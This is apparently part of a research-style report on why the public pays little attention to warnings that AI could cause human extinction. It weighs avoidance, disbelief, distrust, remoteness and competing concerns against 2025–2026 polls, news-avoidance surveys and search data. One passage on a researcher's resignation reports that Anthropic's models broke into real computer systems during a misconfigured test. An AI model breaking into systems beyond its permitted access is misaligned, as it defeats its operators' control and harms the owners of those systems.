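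The nuclear research suggests that people can also err in the opposite direction, by assuming too much agreement. Fiske describes a study in which college students' views on nuclear war resembled the views they thought their parents held, but not their parents' actual views. Their families didn't discuss the subject, so the mistake went uncorrected. People similarly overestimate how much their friends agree with them. A worried person who makes this mistake would expect a sympathetic hearing and have less reason to keep quiet.

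### Talking about AI

Nobody appears to have published a study like Norgaard's on how families and colleagues talk about AI catastrophe. The evidence is mostly personal anecdotes and campaigners' impressions. PauseAI recalls people laughing on camera when the subject first came up at the White House, and says that worried people may keep quiet for fear of being called cultists or conspiracy theorists. It also argues that people judge what is normal by their friends and online feeds, where almost everyone is talking about something else. If this is right, some of the silence about AI is closer to the office example than to the ostrich effect.

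One stock response in conversations about AI, which PauseAI mentions, is that people have always predicted the end of the world and have always been wrong. The speaker may be making a considered argument or trying to end the conversation, and the best clue is what they do next. A sceptic should be willing to hear a reply, while someone who wants to escape the subject will move on before hearing one.

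The comparison with Bygdaby has limits. Almost everyone there accepted that the climate was changing, so their silence needed some explanation besides disbelief. Many people don't accept that AI could cause human extinction, which may be enough to explain why they don't discuss it. Guilt should also matter less, since most people have done far less to create advanced AI than Norwegians have done to produce oil, but helplessness could help explain silence about AI as well as about climate change.

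### Do AI researchers avoid the subject?

Guilt and threats to identity should matter most among people who build AI. Yoshua Bengio admitted that he hadn't wanted to think too much about the danger. He said the same was probably true of others, and asked why Geoffrey Hinton hadn't thought about it earlier either. In the interview PauseAI quotes, Bengio explained that it is hard on the ego to accept that decades of one's work might be very dangerous. PauseAI finds it unsurprising that some of the fiercest deniers of AI risk are AI researchers.

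Another researcher, Jeff Clune, said that it was "almost dangerous from a career perspective to admit you were worried". Like Bengio's account, this is a personal anecdote, but Clune is describing people who hid their worry from colleagues, while Bengio says he avoided the thought himself. A field full of people hiding their worry could look complacent from the outside, and each of them might think that hardly anyone else was concerned.

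Prominent figures in AI often discuss extinction, at least in public. *Why They Disagree* analysed interviews from Lex Fridman's podcast, whose guests include leading supporters and critics of AI. Existential risk was among the most discussed and most polarised topics, with 106 pessimistic conclusions and 87 optimistic ones. The two sides differed mainly in their forecasts and beliefs about causes. Yann LeCun, an optimist, and Roman Yampolskiy, a pessimist, both regard extinction as unacceptable and agree about what AI can do today. They disagree about how quickly it will improve and whether people could recover from a failure. LeCun argues that people have always developed countermeasures to new technologies, while Yampolskiy replies that there would be no second chance after an extinction.

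LeCun is clearly willing to discuss the subject. He could still have reached his conclusion because it suits him, but so could a pessimist whose career depends on the danger being real, and the paper makes no claim about anyone's motives. Pessimistic conclusions had slightly more supporting points than optimistic ones (an average of 5.85, against 5.47), and the paper suggests that pessimists may have felt they had to argue harder.

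Podcast interviews are a poor test of conversational avoidance, however, because the host can raise the subject and expects an answer. A better test would be whether AI researchers bring up extinction with one another at lunch, when nobody has asked. An observer could find out by spending a year inside an AI company, just as Norgaard spent a year in Bygdaby.

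## Opinion surveys: concern about AI, its low priority and the rival explanations

Pollsters have asked many thousands of people what they think of AI, though nobody has spent a year listening to how a town talks about it. Most people polled say they are worried, but very few rank AI among the main problems facing their country, and hardly any have joined a protest about it. Some campaigners blame this gap on avoidance.

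### How many people think AI could destroy humanity

In October 2025 YouGov asked 1,770 American adults, on behalf of Yahoo News, how likely AI was to destroy humanity. Just over half thought it somewhat or very likely, according to SmarterArticles' blog post *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026). The American magazine The Argument surveyed 3,008 registered voters around the start of June 2026 and found a share about half as large (Jain, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, 2026).

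More polls followed Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in September. POLITICO's poll ran from 13 to 15 September, and Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026) reported the main result. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) was published on 30 September. ABC News, the Washington Post and Ipsos published theirs in October. The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* summarised it.

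| Poll | What respondents agreed with | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Yahoo/YouGov, October 2025 | AI is somewhat or very likely to destroy humanity | 53% |
| The Argument, May–June 2026 | Humanity is likely to go extinct because of AI | 27% |
| POLITICO, September 2026 | There is at least a moderate risk that AI will someday destroy humanity | 63% |
| Quinnipiac, September 2026 | Very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival | 73% |
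| ABC/Post/Ipsos, October 2026 | There is a high risk of human extinction due to AI | 33% |

Much of the difference between polls comes from wording. Quinnipiac's 73% includes 35% who were only "somewhat concerned" about something that could "potentially" happen, an answer people could give even if they thought it unlikely. In POLITICO's poll, 17% called the destruction of humanity almost certain and another 20% called the risk significant. That total of 37% is close to the 33% who told Ipsos that the risk was high. So about a third of Americans seem to regard extinction as a serious danger, and roughly another third are uneasy about it.

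The difference between 53% and 27% is harder to explain. YouGov surveyed all adults and The Argument surveyed only registered voters, but that is unlikely to halve the figure. People weren't growing calmer either, since the share of Americans who told Pew Research Center that they were more concerned than excited about AI rose from 37% in 2021 to 52% by mid-2026. A likely reason is that many people have no settled view, so their answers depend on how the question is asked.

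SmarterArticles says that the September warnings made more people believe in the danger. But no pollster in the table had asked the same question about the danger before and after the warnings, so the rise may come from differences in wording. Quinnipiac did repeat a milder question, and in September 53% of Americans thought AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives, almost the same as in March.

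### Where AI ranks

In June 2025 the Seismic Foundation, whose staff co-wrote *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, surveyed about 2,000 people each in the United States, the United Kingdom, France, Germany and Poland. They ranked the use of AI as a less important problem than war, climate change, mental health or unemployment.

Believing that AI would probably cause human extinction had almost no visible effect on how high voters ranked it as an issue. When The Argument asked voters for their top two issues, 6% named AI. Overall, 27% of voters thought extinction likely, and Jain reports that 25% of voters thought so but didn't name AI. Only about 2% of voters therefore thought extinction likely and named AI, while the other 4% who named it didn't think extinction likely. This means about 7% of those who thought extinction likely named AI, compared with between 5% and 6% of everyone else, and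 rounding alone could produce a difference that small.

AI looks much more important when people rate each worry separately instead of choosing between them. Pew Research Center surveyed 5,062 adults around the start of October for *Cost Concerns Dominate as Public’s Economic Ratings Turn More Negative* (2026). Half were very concerned about AI's role in the economy, slightly more than the 48% who were very concerned about people being unable to find work.

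Chapman University's annual survey of American fears gives a similar picture. Marketplace's *AI is high on the list of what Americans fear most* (2026) reports that harm from AI to the political process ranked third and harm to the economy seventh. According to Gazzetta.gr's *Η τεχνητή νοημοσύνη μπήκε για πρώτη φορά στους 10 μεγαλύτερους φόβους*, a Greek report on the survey, this was the first year the researchers asked specifically about AI. The ranking therefore can't show whether fear has grown, though Marketplace describes AI as climbing the ranks. About 52% were afraid of harm to politics, roughly as many as feared that someone they loved would become seriously ill.

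Polls can also miss concern about an issue by leaving it off their lists. AI was not among the 16 national worries Gallup measured in March 2026, so respondents couldn't choose it, yet SmarterArticles treats its absence as evidence of indifference. Surveys that did include AI give better evidence. In an AP-NORC survey conducted before the midterm elections of November 2026 and described in EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026), Americans put the economy and living costs well ahead of AI. The AI Policy Institute's *AI Safety Majority Report* (2026), a poll by an advocacy group, found that 74% of likely voters expected AI to become a more important political issue, so many people may see it as a priority for later.

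### What people have done about it

On 28 February 2026 about 300 people marched through King's Cross in London, past the offices of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta. PauseAI, which organised the march with Pull the Plug, described it as the largest AI safety protest ever. SmarterArticles cites the turnout as evidence that September's warnings had little effect on people, but the march took place more than six months before them. Better evidence is that in mid-October, a month after the warnings, SmarterArticles could point to no huge petition, consumer boycott or bloc of single-issue voters.

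None of these pollsters appears to have asked people whether they had written to a politician or given money because of the danger. Search records measure attention rather than those actions. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* reports that searches for "AI extinction" stayed extremely low through the scientists' open letters of 2023 and the international summit at Bletchley Park that followed. Those records end in 2025, before the online panic about Coxon's warning.

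By the November elections, attention had risen but civic action against the risk of extinction was still weak. Voters had, however, mobilised over AI data centres. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reported that the centres were a major factor for more than half of voters, though not the most crucial issue, and that large majorities opposed having one in their own community. Sherrod Brown in Ohio and Gina Hinojosa in Texas, who made data centres central to their campaigns, both won. Earlier CBS polling had traced the opposition mainly to concerns about the environment and local resources, so it is weak evidence about fear of extinction, but it does show that Americans who dislike AI will act on that dislike in some circumstances.

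### Worried for society, less worried for oneself

People tend to worry more about AI's effects on society than about its effects on their own lives. Travis M. surveyed 403 Americans in October 2025 for *What's scaring people about AI?*, a study for the website Clearer Thinking. Of these, 55% were highly concerned about AI's effects on society, but only 35% were highly concerned about its effects on their own lives. 43% were more concerned for society than for themselves, and 2.4% were more concerned for themselves.

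Other pollsters have found the same gap. In the Ipsos poll, 57% said AI was bad for society and 49% said it was bad for them personally. Fox News found that 43% of voters thought AI made no difference to their own lives, while 30% said the same of the economy. The gap is widest over jobs. In March 2026, 70% of Americans told the Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) that AI would reduce the number of jobs, but only 30% of employed people were concerned that it would make their own jobs obsolete, up nine points from a year earlier. Saad (2026), in *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology*, reports a similar rise in Gallup's polling, from 20% to 27%.

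When more people expect AI to have a major impact on workers in general than on themselves, they could all be right, so the gap isn't necessarily a sign of denial. Suppose AI is going to transform the jobs of four workers in ten, and all ten know which four. All ten would say that AI will have a major impact on workers in general, but only four would say the same about themselves.

Ford makes this argument formally in *Substance or Spectacle?* (2026), using answers that 5,145 workers gave Pew in December 2022. About 71% expected AI to have a major impact on workers generally over the next 20 years, and about 40% expected a major impact on themselves. Nobody yet knows which workers are right about their own jobs, so Ford argues that we can't tell from the size of the gap whether people are fooling themselves.

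He looks instead at how the gap varies with AI use. His "translation rate" measures how much more likely someone is to expect a major impact on herself if she expects one on workers generally. If using AI makes the threat more vivid, the rate should be higher among heavy users. If people protect themselves by dwelling on what AI can't do, it should be lower, because heavy users know its limits best and have the most to fear. If people simply tend to think they are safer than others, use should make no difference.

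After weighting light users to resemble heavy users in age, income, industry and other characteristics, Ford found a rate of about 0.40 among light users and 0.50 among heavy users. Heavy users, who had the most reason to reassure themselves, were therefore the most likely to see the threat as applying to them, which counts against avoidance as an explanation.

The evidence is indirect, though. Ford treats answers about a "major impact" as concern, but Pew's respondents could have had a welcome impact in mind. Heavy users may also differ from light users in ways he couldn't adjust for. Finally, 35% of the workers counted as heavy users in December 2022, when ChatGPT had been public for only a few weeks. Most of them must have meant some other kind of AI, and may never have seen it do work like theirs.

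Chapman's researchers found that people who used AI at least weekly were less afraid of what it would do to politics than people who never used it (46% versus 55%). This doesn't contradict Ford, who found that heavy users apply their expectations to themselves more, not that they worry more about society.

People have much less reason to rate their own risk below humanity's when the risk is extinction, because an AI that killed everyone would kill them too. A 70-year-old could reasonably expect extinction to happen after her own death, but a 25-year-old who saw a 20% chance that AI would kill everyone within 30 years and a 5% chance that it would kill her would be contradicting herself. Pollsters could check for this by asking for both numbers. The gaps they have measured so far concern jobs and AI's effects in general.

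### Too remote to worry about

Jain and his colleague Kobe Yank-Jacobs think the danger stays theoretical for voters until they see AI affecting their own lives. They point out that voters oppose banning automation in most industries but make exceptions for software engineering and manufacturing, the two already most exposed to AI.

POLITICO asked whether AI would "someday" destroy humanity, which allows for a similar explanation. A person can be almost certain that it will but expect it to happen long after her grandchildren have died.

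Voters neglect other abstract dangers too. *Poll: Inflation Tops US Voter Concerns* (Rowland, 2026) describes a Center Square poll in which 46% of registered voters put inflation among their top three issues, while 13% chose the national debt and government spending. The government was paying more in interest than it spent on defence. Karlyn Bowman, who has studied American opinion since the 1970s, explained that everyone feels rising prices, while the debt is "more abstract". It seems unlikely that voters avoid thinking about the debt because it frightens them.

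*From Catastrophic to Concrete* gives fear of death as the first reason for the weak response to AI warnings, but its search data better fit the explanation that the threat seems remote. Searches for "AI regulation" were close to zero until late August 2025, when newspapers reported the suicide of Adam Raine after his conversations with a chatbot. People looked this story up even though the death of a child is among the most painful subjects. The paper attributes their interest to how easily parents could imagine it happening in their own family.

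### Doubting the warning or the people who give it

Two-thirds of the people Ipsos questioned did not say there was a high risk of extinction, and most of them have little reason to campaign against a danger they doubt. Disbelief was more common among Republicans, as we might expect when the president calls the warnings a hoax. Only 24% of them saw a high risk, compared with 40% of Democrats. But disbelief can't explain why some voters told The Argument that extinction was likely and still left AI out of their top issues, unless they didn't mean what they said.

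Some people instead doubt the people giving the warnings. Serazio, who argues that talk of extinction helps to sell AI, notes that researchers and executives called for an immediate pause in March 2023. Companies then invested hundreds of billions of dollars, and OpenAI and Anthropic are now considering trillion-dollar stock market listings. Someone who remembers the earlier alarm could reasonably take the new one less seriously. But Serazio's own research is on television advertisements for AI, so it shows how companies promote the technology, not how audiences interpret the warnings.

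Quinnipiac found that 74% of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, but 73% were concerned about human survival, so at least 47% were both distrustful and concerned. About half of POLITICO's respondents thought that AI leaders who warn of the danger believe what they say. Distrust doesn't seem to stop people from worrying, and it could easily make them worry more, since a dangerous technology is more alarming when people they don't trust control it.

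Most people also picture the danger differently from campaigners. In a Quinnipiac poll, 52% of respondents were more concerned about humans using AI to do harm, and 33% were more concerned about autonomous AI agents. Someone worried mainly about criminals or governments may see no reason to follow arguments about machines that nobody can control.

### Nothing to be done

The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) quotes Ron Theusch, a 58-year-old truck driver in rural Minnesota. He brought up *The Terminator*, a film in which robots set out to kill everyone, and said, "I really don't have anything I can do to control it". He is a poor example of avoidance because he was willing to talk about the danger and even to picture it.

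It is unclear how many people feel the same. Axios' *Youth poll* (2026) reports fatalism about AI among Americans aged 18 to 34, but its figures measure other things, such as whether respondents know someone who has lost a job to AI. In the AP-NORC poll that Theusch took part in, about eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, so they evidently think that somebody could do something. But few thought either party was better at handling AI, so a voter who cared only about AI would have struggled to choose between them.

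People have opposed data centres, which they have some power to stop. A town can refuse planning permission, and its residents can go to the meeting where councillors decide. We would expect this opposition if people stay quiet about extinction because they see no way to influence it. But remoteness would also explain the difference, because a data centre affects its neighbours directly. Susan Fiske's finding that antinuclear activists differed from other Americans mainly in believing that citizens could help prevent a war is better evidence for powerlessness, though it comes from another danger and another era.

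### More pressing concerns

The share of Americans who told Pew they were very concerned about petrol and energy prices rose from 43% in January 2026, before the United States went to war with Iran, to 74% in October. Nearly as many were very concerned about the price of food (73%) and healthcare (69%).

Saad (2026) reports in *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* that the economy, healthcare and the Iran war also topped voters' list of election issues. According to UA.News' *Gallup names top concerns of US voters ahead of elections*, half of voters called the economy extremely important to their vote, and half said the same of healthcare. Climate change came last of the 11 topics, at 29%.

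When a poll lets people name only two top issues, AI has to compete with expenses they face every week, so they may leave it out without avoiding information about it. Someone might read every article about AI that she comes across and still tell The Argument that she cares most about her rent and insurance.

Competing concerns don't fully explain why a voter who says she worries about AI ranks it below the price of petrol. If she thought AI would probably kill her children, she would hardly put petrol first. She may also think the danger is remote, believe in it only weakly, or assume that her vote can affect prices but not AI.

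### The sceptics' objection

All these explanations, and the word "avoidance" itself, assume that the warnings deserve a stronger response than they get. People who ignore astrology, for example, are rarely described as avoiding information about it. A sceptic can say that most people hear a speculative claim that experts dispute and give it about as much attention as it deserves.

*From Catastrophic to Concrete* is open to this criticism. It says that logical analysis and leading experts support the view that AI poses existential risks, and then looks for psychological barriers that stop the public from accepting it. It suggests that much of the population may be "constitutionally incapable" of engaging with the message. It gives less attention to the possibility that people understand the message but find it unconvincing, although it cites research in which both experts and the public consider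 catastrophe unlikely.

The objection works well against claims of denial, which assume the warning is sound, but less well against claims that people avoid information. A man who refuses a scan because he is terrified of cancer is avoiding information, even if the scan would have shown he was healthy. Similarly, a person could avoid an article about AI out of dread even if the article were entirely wrong.

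But anyone who makes this claim needs evidence that people feel dread. Neither the soundness of the warning nor the public's silence is a substitute for that evidence.

### What each explanation predicts

| Explanation | Does attention fall as the news gets worse? | Does it recover when people are offered something to do? | Who turns away? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoidance | Yes | Yes in Witte's model, but a list of protective measures did not reduce refusals in experiments on air pollution | Usually the most worried |
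| Indifference to remote risks | No, and it rises if the danger starts to seem close | Hardly | The least worried |
| Disbelief | No, unless the news is convincing | No | The least worried |
| Distrust of the warners | Only if the news comes from people they distrust | Only if someone they trust proposes it | People who trust AI companies least, however worried they are |
| Powerlessness | No, but more news may not lead to more action | Yes | Worried people who see no remedy |
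| More pressing concerns | No, but it falls when other news gets worse | A little, if the action is quick | People with the most urgent problems of their own |

Avoidance is the only explanation that clearly predicts people will pay less attention when the news about AI gets worse. In September 2026 the news got much worse, and attention rose. This is evidence against avoidance as an explanation for the public as a whole, although a minority could have turned away unnoticed among the millions who had just discovered the subject.

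The middle column is less useful for separating avoidance from powerlessness, because people who stopped paying attention for either reason may start again when they hear of a plan. The two groups should respond differently to an offer of information without a plan. If hearing it took no effort, people who merely feel powerless would not mind, but those protecting themselves from a fear they can't act on would still refuse.

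The last column gives the clearest test, but it can't be done with polls that report worry and priorities separately. The Argument's poll comes closest. Respondents who thought extinction was likely gave AI about the same priority as everyone else did. We would expect this if some of them avoided thinking about AI, but also if they held the belief only loosely.

### Worried, but not reading on

Someone who had completely avoided the warnings would not be worried about them. If 73% of Americans are at least somewhat concerned that AI could threaten human survival, most Americans have not completely avoided the idea. Complete avoidance could be common only among the 25% who said they were not concerned, and many of those have surely heard the warnings and rejected them. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) likewise reports that most Americans worry that AI will act on its own to harm people.

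These figures are weaker evidence against avoidance than they seem, because the question itself contains the warning. Someone who had never thought about extinction could hear a pollster describe it, find it worrying, and say so. A poll measures how people react to an idea once it is put to them, not whether they would have sought it out.

People can also say they are worried and still avoid further detail. The investor in Karlsson and colleagues' model knows that the market has fallen and would tell a pollster that she was concerned about her savings, but she still doesn't log in. A reader could similarly know that prominent scientists fear extinction, be frightened by it, and skip every article that explains why. The 73% would include this reader, as well as someone who reads all those articles and someone who found the headline mildly worrying and soon forgot it.

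To tell these people apart, a pollster could ask what they had read about the danger in the past month and whether they had ever deliberately skipped a story about it. The most likely avoiders would be people who are very worried and say the stories upset them, but have read almost nothing.

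## News surveys and audience records: do people skip coverage of AI dangers?

News researchers already ask people in surveys whether they skip all news or stories on particular topics. Websites, search engines and social media companies also record what people open or look up, and these records provide a check on the survey answers.

The surveys measure news avoidance, which means deliberately skipping news in general or on a chosen topic. This is broader than information avoidance, because people can also skip news that bores them, takes too long or seems untrustworthy.

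### Skipping the news in general

The best-known survey of news avoidance is the Digital News Report, an annual study by the Reuters Institute at the University of Oxford that covered 48 markets in 2025. Its researchers ask people whether they find themselves actively trying to avoid the news these days. In 2025, 40% said they did so often or sometimes, according to *Ten talking points from the Reuters Institute Digital News Report 2025*, a summary for journalists. The share was 29% in 2017 and has never been higher than in 2025.

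The most common reason for avoiding the news, given by 39%, was that it put people in a bad mood. Another 31% felt overwhelmed, 30% thought there was too much coverage of conflict, and 20% felt powerless to act on what they learned. The figures total more than 100%, so people could evidently give more than one reason.

Of the reasons people gave for skipping news, its effect on their mood is the closest to information avoidance, because it means turning down news in order to feel better. People cited powerlessness about half as often. If people skip AI stories for the same reasons they skip other news, making the stories less gloomy would address more of the problem than adding a plan of action. But these reasons are self-reported, and people can easily describe dread as having nothing they can do, as James Watson's remark about his Alzheimer's result shows.

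Some people skip the news because they can't follow it. In the UK, 12% of people under 35 gave this reason, compared with 3% of older people. An article on why a highly capable AI might turn against its makers is harder to follow than most news, so some readers who give up on it will be confused rather than afraid. The summary also mentions AI itself as a possible cause of news avoidance, because AI-generated content makes people less sure what is authentic and adds to how much they have to sort through.

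In Leibniz-HBI's *Why More and More People Are Avoiding the News* (2026), Julia Behre, who helped lead the German part of the 2026 study, says that 72% of German internet users avoid the news at least occasionally. This figure isn't comparable with the 40% from 2025, which leaves out people who avoid the news only occasionally. Only 15% of German adults avoid it frequently, according to Leibniz-HBI's *News Fatigue*. Germans also cited low mood most often as a reason, and many felt burdened by coverage of wars or overwhelmed by the volume of news.

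Behre notes that avoidance rose especially sharply during the COVID-19 pandemic, partly because so much of the news was about one subject. People had followed the pandemic before they grew tired of it. If warnings about AI dominated the news in the same way, avoidance might rise after a period of intense interest.

General news avoidance could help explain why AI ranks so low among voters' concerns, but only if it reduces concern about AI more than concern about inflation, which ranks near the top. Someone who skips all news misses stories about both. Avoidance may still have this uneven effect because people also learn about prices in shops, while they learn about the risk of extinction almost entirely from the media. AI's low ranking would then be partly a side effect of people avoiding news about war and politics, whether or not they dread AI.

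### What Americans say they skip

For *The Evolving News Landscape* (2026), the Media Insight Project, a collaboration between American universities, the American Press Institute and AP-NORC, asked 1,092 adults and 1,009 teenagers about particular topics and settings in February 2026.

| What people try to avoid | Often or sometimes |
|---|---|
| News stories about celebrities | 71% |
| News when on social media | 68% |
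| News stories about Donald Trump | 62% |
| News when talking with friends or family | 62% |
| News when on their phone | 61% |
| News stories about national government and politics | 57% |
| News in general | 54% |
| News stories about local government and politics | 53% |

None of the eight items concerns AI, so the survey can't show how many people avoid news about it. Celebrity news is the most avoided item, and presumably hardly anyone skips it out of dread. So if a poll found that 60% of Americans avoid stories about AI, we couldn't conclude that AI frightens them.

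Stories about Trump are a better parallel, because many people find them upsetting. Democrats are more likely than Republicans to avoid them (68% versus 50%), as we would expect if people avoid news they think they will dislike. But half of Republicans avoid them too, so much of the avoidance may come from hearing about Trump every day.

The Trump figures also show that people can avoid coverage of a subject they care about. A Democrat who can't bear to read about Trump may still vote against his party. She already knows what she thinks and what to do about it, so she loses little by skipping the details. Someone who skips stories about AI is less likely to know these things, because there is no familiar way to act on the subject.

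Kari Norgaard found that people in Bygdaby rarely got beyond small talk about the climate. Many Americans apparently prefer to keep news of any kind out of their conversations, judging by the 62% who avoid it when talking with friends or family. A family that never talks about extinction from AI may therefore be avoiding news in general, including the war with Iran, rather than AI in particular.

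Of the Media Insight Project's respondents, 35% strongly agreed that the news was stressful, and 32% strongly agreed that its volume made them want to disengage. Only 10% felt strongly that the news they followed gave them a hopeful view of the world.

The Pew Research Center found similar weariness when it surveyed 3,560 adults in December 2025. 52% said the amount of news wore them out, and 60% had at some time reduced how much they followed (Eddy, Lipka and colleagues, 2026, *Americans' Complicated Relationship With News*). That 60% would include people who cut back briefly and then resumed following the news daily. Eddy and colleagues give no separate figure for news about AI in their main findings.

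The survey results suggest that people avoid news because it seems irrelevant, as well as because it distresses them. 48% of Americans thought most of the news they came across had nothing to do with their lives, 34% said the news did not help them at all in making everyday decisions, and 37% said it did not help them improve their community. For these people, most news has little instrumental value, and that probably includes warnings that AI might kill everyone.

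Pew also asked Americans how they get news. Half mostly look for it, down from 60% in 2019, and the other half mostly happen to come across it. Even more people, 64%, mostly come across opinions by chance, while 21% mostly seek them out. A researcher's warning about extinction is partly news and partly opinion, so many people will hear it only if a friend or an app shows it to them.

### Tired of hearing about AI

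Talker Research (2026), a commercial polling company, surveyed 2,000 American adults online from 5 to 8 March 2026, and 54% said they were "getting tired of hearing" about AI. Campaigners might conclude from this that most people have stopped listening to warnings.

But the respondents were probably thinking of AI as a product that companies promote too heavily. In the same poll, 46% said that AI was everywhere and nearly impossible to escape, and another 29% felt that social media or their employers were pushing it on them. Nearly half (48%) thought it had only partly lived up to what they had been told it could do. The published results contain nothing on extinction or any other catastrophe.

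People's plans for getting away from AI also suggest that they wanted to escape the technology itself. One person proposed renting a cabin on a lake in Minnesota and unplugging every device, and another would destroy their phone. Someone who dreaded reading about extinction could keep the phone and skip the articles. Talker Research also quotes a software engineer, Siddhant Khare, who was worn out by checking the code that AI wrote for him and by learning one new tool after another.

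Only 30% of respondents to the Talker Research poll viewed AI negatively. Even if all of them were tired of hearing about it, at least 24% of respondents were tired of it without having a negative view. These people are unlikely to be hiding from a danger they believe in. The poll can't rule out dread among the rest, because some people may say they are tired of a subject when it upsets them, and Talker Research did not break down fatigue by respondents' opinion of AI.

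Being tired of AI promotion could still make people ignore warnings. A person who has seen AI advertised on her phone, her fridge and her bank's website may skip any headline with "AI" in it, including one about extinction. Her reason for skipping it is unrelated to the warning's content, so making the warning less frightening wouldn't get her to read it, but a headline that didn't look like another AI story might.

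A more useful poll would ask separately about product launches, predictions about jobs and warnings of catastrophe. If people were equally tired of all three, fatigue would explain their answers. If they were happy to read about new products but avoided the warnings, dread would be a better explanation, though they might also not believe the warnings.

### Do people click on bad news?

Records of what people read lead to different conclusions than surveys about avoidance. The strongest evidence comes from Upworthy, an American website that tested several headlines for the same story on randomly chosen visitors. In *Negativity drives online news consumption* (Nature Human Behaviour, 2023), Robertson, Pröllochs and colleagues analysed about 105,000 of these headlines, which drew about 5.7 million clicks from more than 370 million views.

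Each extra negative word in a headline of average length raised the click rate by 2.3%, while positive words lowered it. Only the headlines changed, not the stories, so the difference can't have come from bad news being more important.

Negative words in a headline reliably increase clicks, but only slightly. The average headline got about 154 clicks for every 10,000 times it appeared, and one more negative word would raise that to about 158.

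This evidence can be consistent with the 40% who say they avoid the news. Upworthy could record only people who came to its website, and those who found the news too depressing may have stayed away. The same person might also delete her news app because it gets her down, then click on the worst headline she sees on a friend's phone.

A negative headline is not always bad news for the reader, either. The ostrich effect concerns information about one's own money, health or survival, but most Upworthy stories were about other people. Readers might click on a sad story about a stranger's illness and still refuse to open their own test results.

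Robertson and colleagues also found that words associated with sadness raised the click rate, while words associated with fear slightly lowered it. An article about extinction would probably be more frightening than sad, so this finding fits avoidance better than the main result does. But the effect of fear was also small, and far too weak to suggest that a frightening headline drives most readers away.

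### What people search for

A search is better evidence of interest than a click, because the person has to think of the subject herself. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* uses Google Trends, which tracks how often people search for a phrase, to compare worldwide interest in several AI dangers from August 2021 to September 2025.

*From Catastrophic to Concrete* reports that searches for "AI extinction" remained very low but grew unevenly. Interest peaked in late May 2023, when the Center for AI Safety published a statement on extinction signed by many leading AI researchers. Most of that interest then faded.

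Searches for "AI suicide" rose much further. They peaked in April 2023 after news coverage of a Belgian man's death, in October 2024 after coverage of the death of 14-year-old Sewell Setzer III, and in August 2025 after coverage of the death of 16-year-old Adam Raine.

But comparing these searches with those for extinction isn't quite fair. A death involves a named person, a family and often a lawsuit, so readers have plenty to look up. The extinction statement was a single sentence, and someone who read it in a newspaper had little reason to search for more. People who wanted to know more may have typed "Geoffrey Hinton" or "will AI kill us" instead. Google Trends also doesn't show how many searches were made. It scales each chart to its highest point, so when one phrase surges, the others on the chart look close to zero even if thousands of people are searching for them.

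Searches for "AI extinction" also rose slightly in August 2025. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* treats this as a side effect of the interest in suicide. If that is right, reading about a suicide led some people to look up human extinction, the opposite of what a theory based on fear of death would predict. But the paper dates the rise to mid-August and the newspaper stories about suicide to late August, so the connection is uncertain.

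Low search interest could mean either that people are afraid of a subject or that they have never thought of it. Changes in search interest are more informative. Searches rose after the statement of May 2023, but they should have fallen if people generally avoided news about extinction when it got worse.

### The audience for a resignation

Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic on 8 September 2026 seems to have drawn far more attention than any of the events in the search data. He announced it in seven posts on X, accusing Anthropic and OpenAI of racing towards an AI that could improve itself. The Indian newspaper Free Press Journal reported more than 115 million views in *Anthropic Whistleblower Jacob Coxon Says He Quit Before Equity Vested*, an article on his interview with Axios. The count had reached 169 million by 13 September, according to *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026), a post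 on a technology blog.

X counts a view when a post appears on a user's screen, even if the user doesn't read it, and can count the same person more than once, so 169 million views doesn't mean that 169 million people read the warning. If the figure is a total for all seven posts, about 24 million people could have produced it by each scrolling through the whole thread once.

Most of them also did not choose to look. X decides what appears in a user's feed, so a view is closer to forced exposure than to a decision to open an article. But X tends to show a post more widely when people reply to it or share it, so the warning would have been unlikely to spread this far unless many of those who saw it had reacted.

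According to paddo, Coxon's posts drew 28 times as many views as earlier posts by Jan Leike, a safety researcher who resigned from OpenAI in 2024 and criticised the company's priorities. That puts Leike's total at about 6 million. Coxon's message was much more alarming, since he wrote that people building AI believed it could wipe out humanity by the end of the decade. A strong ostrich effect should have made his audience smaller than Leike's.

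Other differences between the two resignations could explain the gap. More people used AI in 2026, and in the same week Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into real computer systems during a misconfigured test, the fourth such incident. Coxon also had unusual support from people still working at the AI companies. The next morning, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that Evan Hubinger had said Coxon was right and acknowledged that Anthropic had no plan yet. According to Free Press Journal's *Meet Jacob Coxon* (2026), Marcus Williams, who monitors AI agents at OpenAI, put the risk of extinction at 70% without stronger regulation or a coordinated slowdown.

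Coxon's credibility probably helped too. He wrote that the fears inside AI companies were not a marketing stunt, and he left two months before his shares in Anthropic were due to vest. People who had dismissed earlier warnings as advertising had less reason to dismiss his. If that is why they paid attention this time, they had ignored earlier warnings out of distrust rather than dread.

His story, like the suicide stories, was also about one person and a definite event, whereas the summit at Bletchley Park, which prompted few searches, was only a meeting of officials. This fits the idea that extinction usually seems too remote to worry about.

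We know less about who viewed the thread. Free Press Journal writes that Coxon became a household name "in tech circles", and people in those circles would have been following AI already. Many of his readers may have been software engineers and investors who saw the thread several times. Axios reported that millions had just discovered the debate, which suggests a wider audience, but a view count can't confirm it.

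It is also unclear how long people stayed interested. A view count only rises, so it can't show whether anyone was still reading a month later, and both figures probably date from within a week of the resignation. Coxon later gave interviews to Wired, Axios and CBS News, so journalists at least thought there was still an audience. Nobody appears to have published a follow-up like the one Susan Fiske reports for *The Day After*.

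### Refusing to look, or looking and moving on

People who refuse to look at a warning and people who look for two minutes and move on may both do nothing about AI. Campaigners may need to give those who refuse a less upsetting introduction to the subject, while those who looked need a reason to come back. The two groups should also look different in audience records.

| What the records should show | If people refuse to look | If people look and move on | If people never come across it |
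|---|---|---|---|
| When a warning gets more alarming | Fewer people open stories about it | More people open them, at least at first | No change unless coverage spreads |
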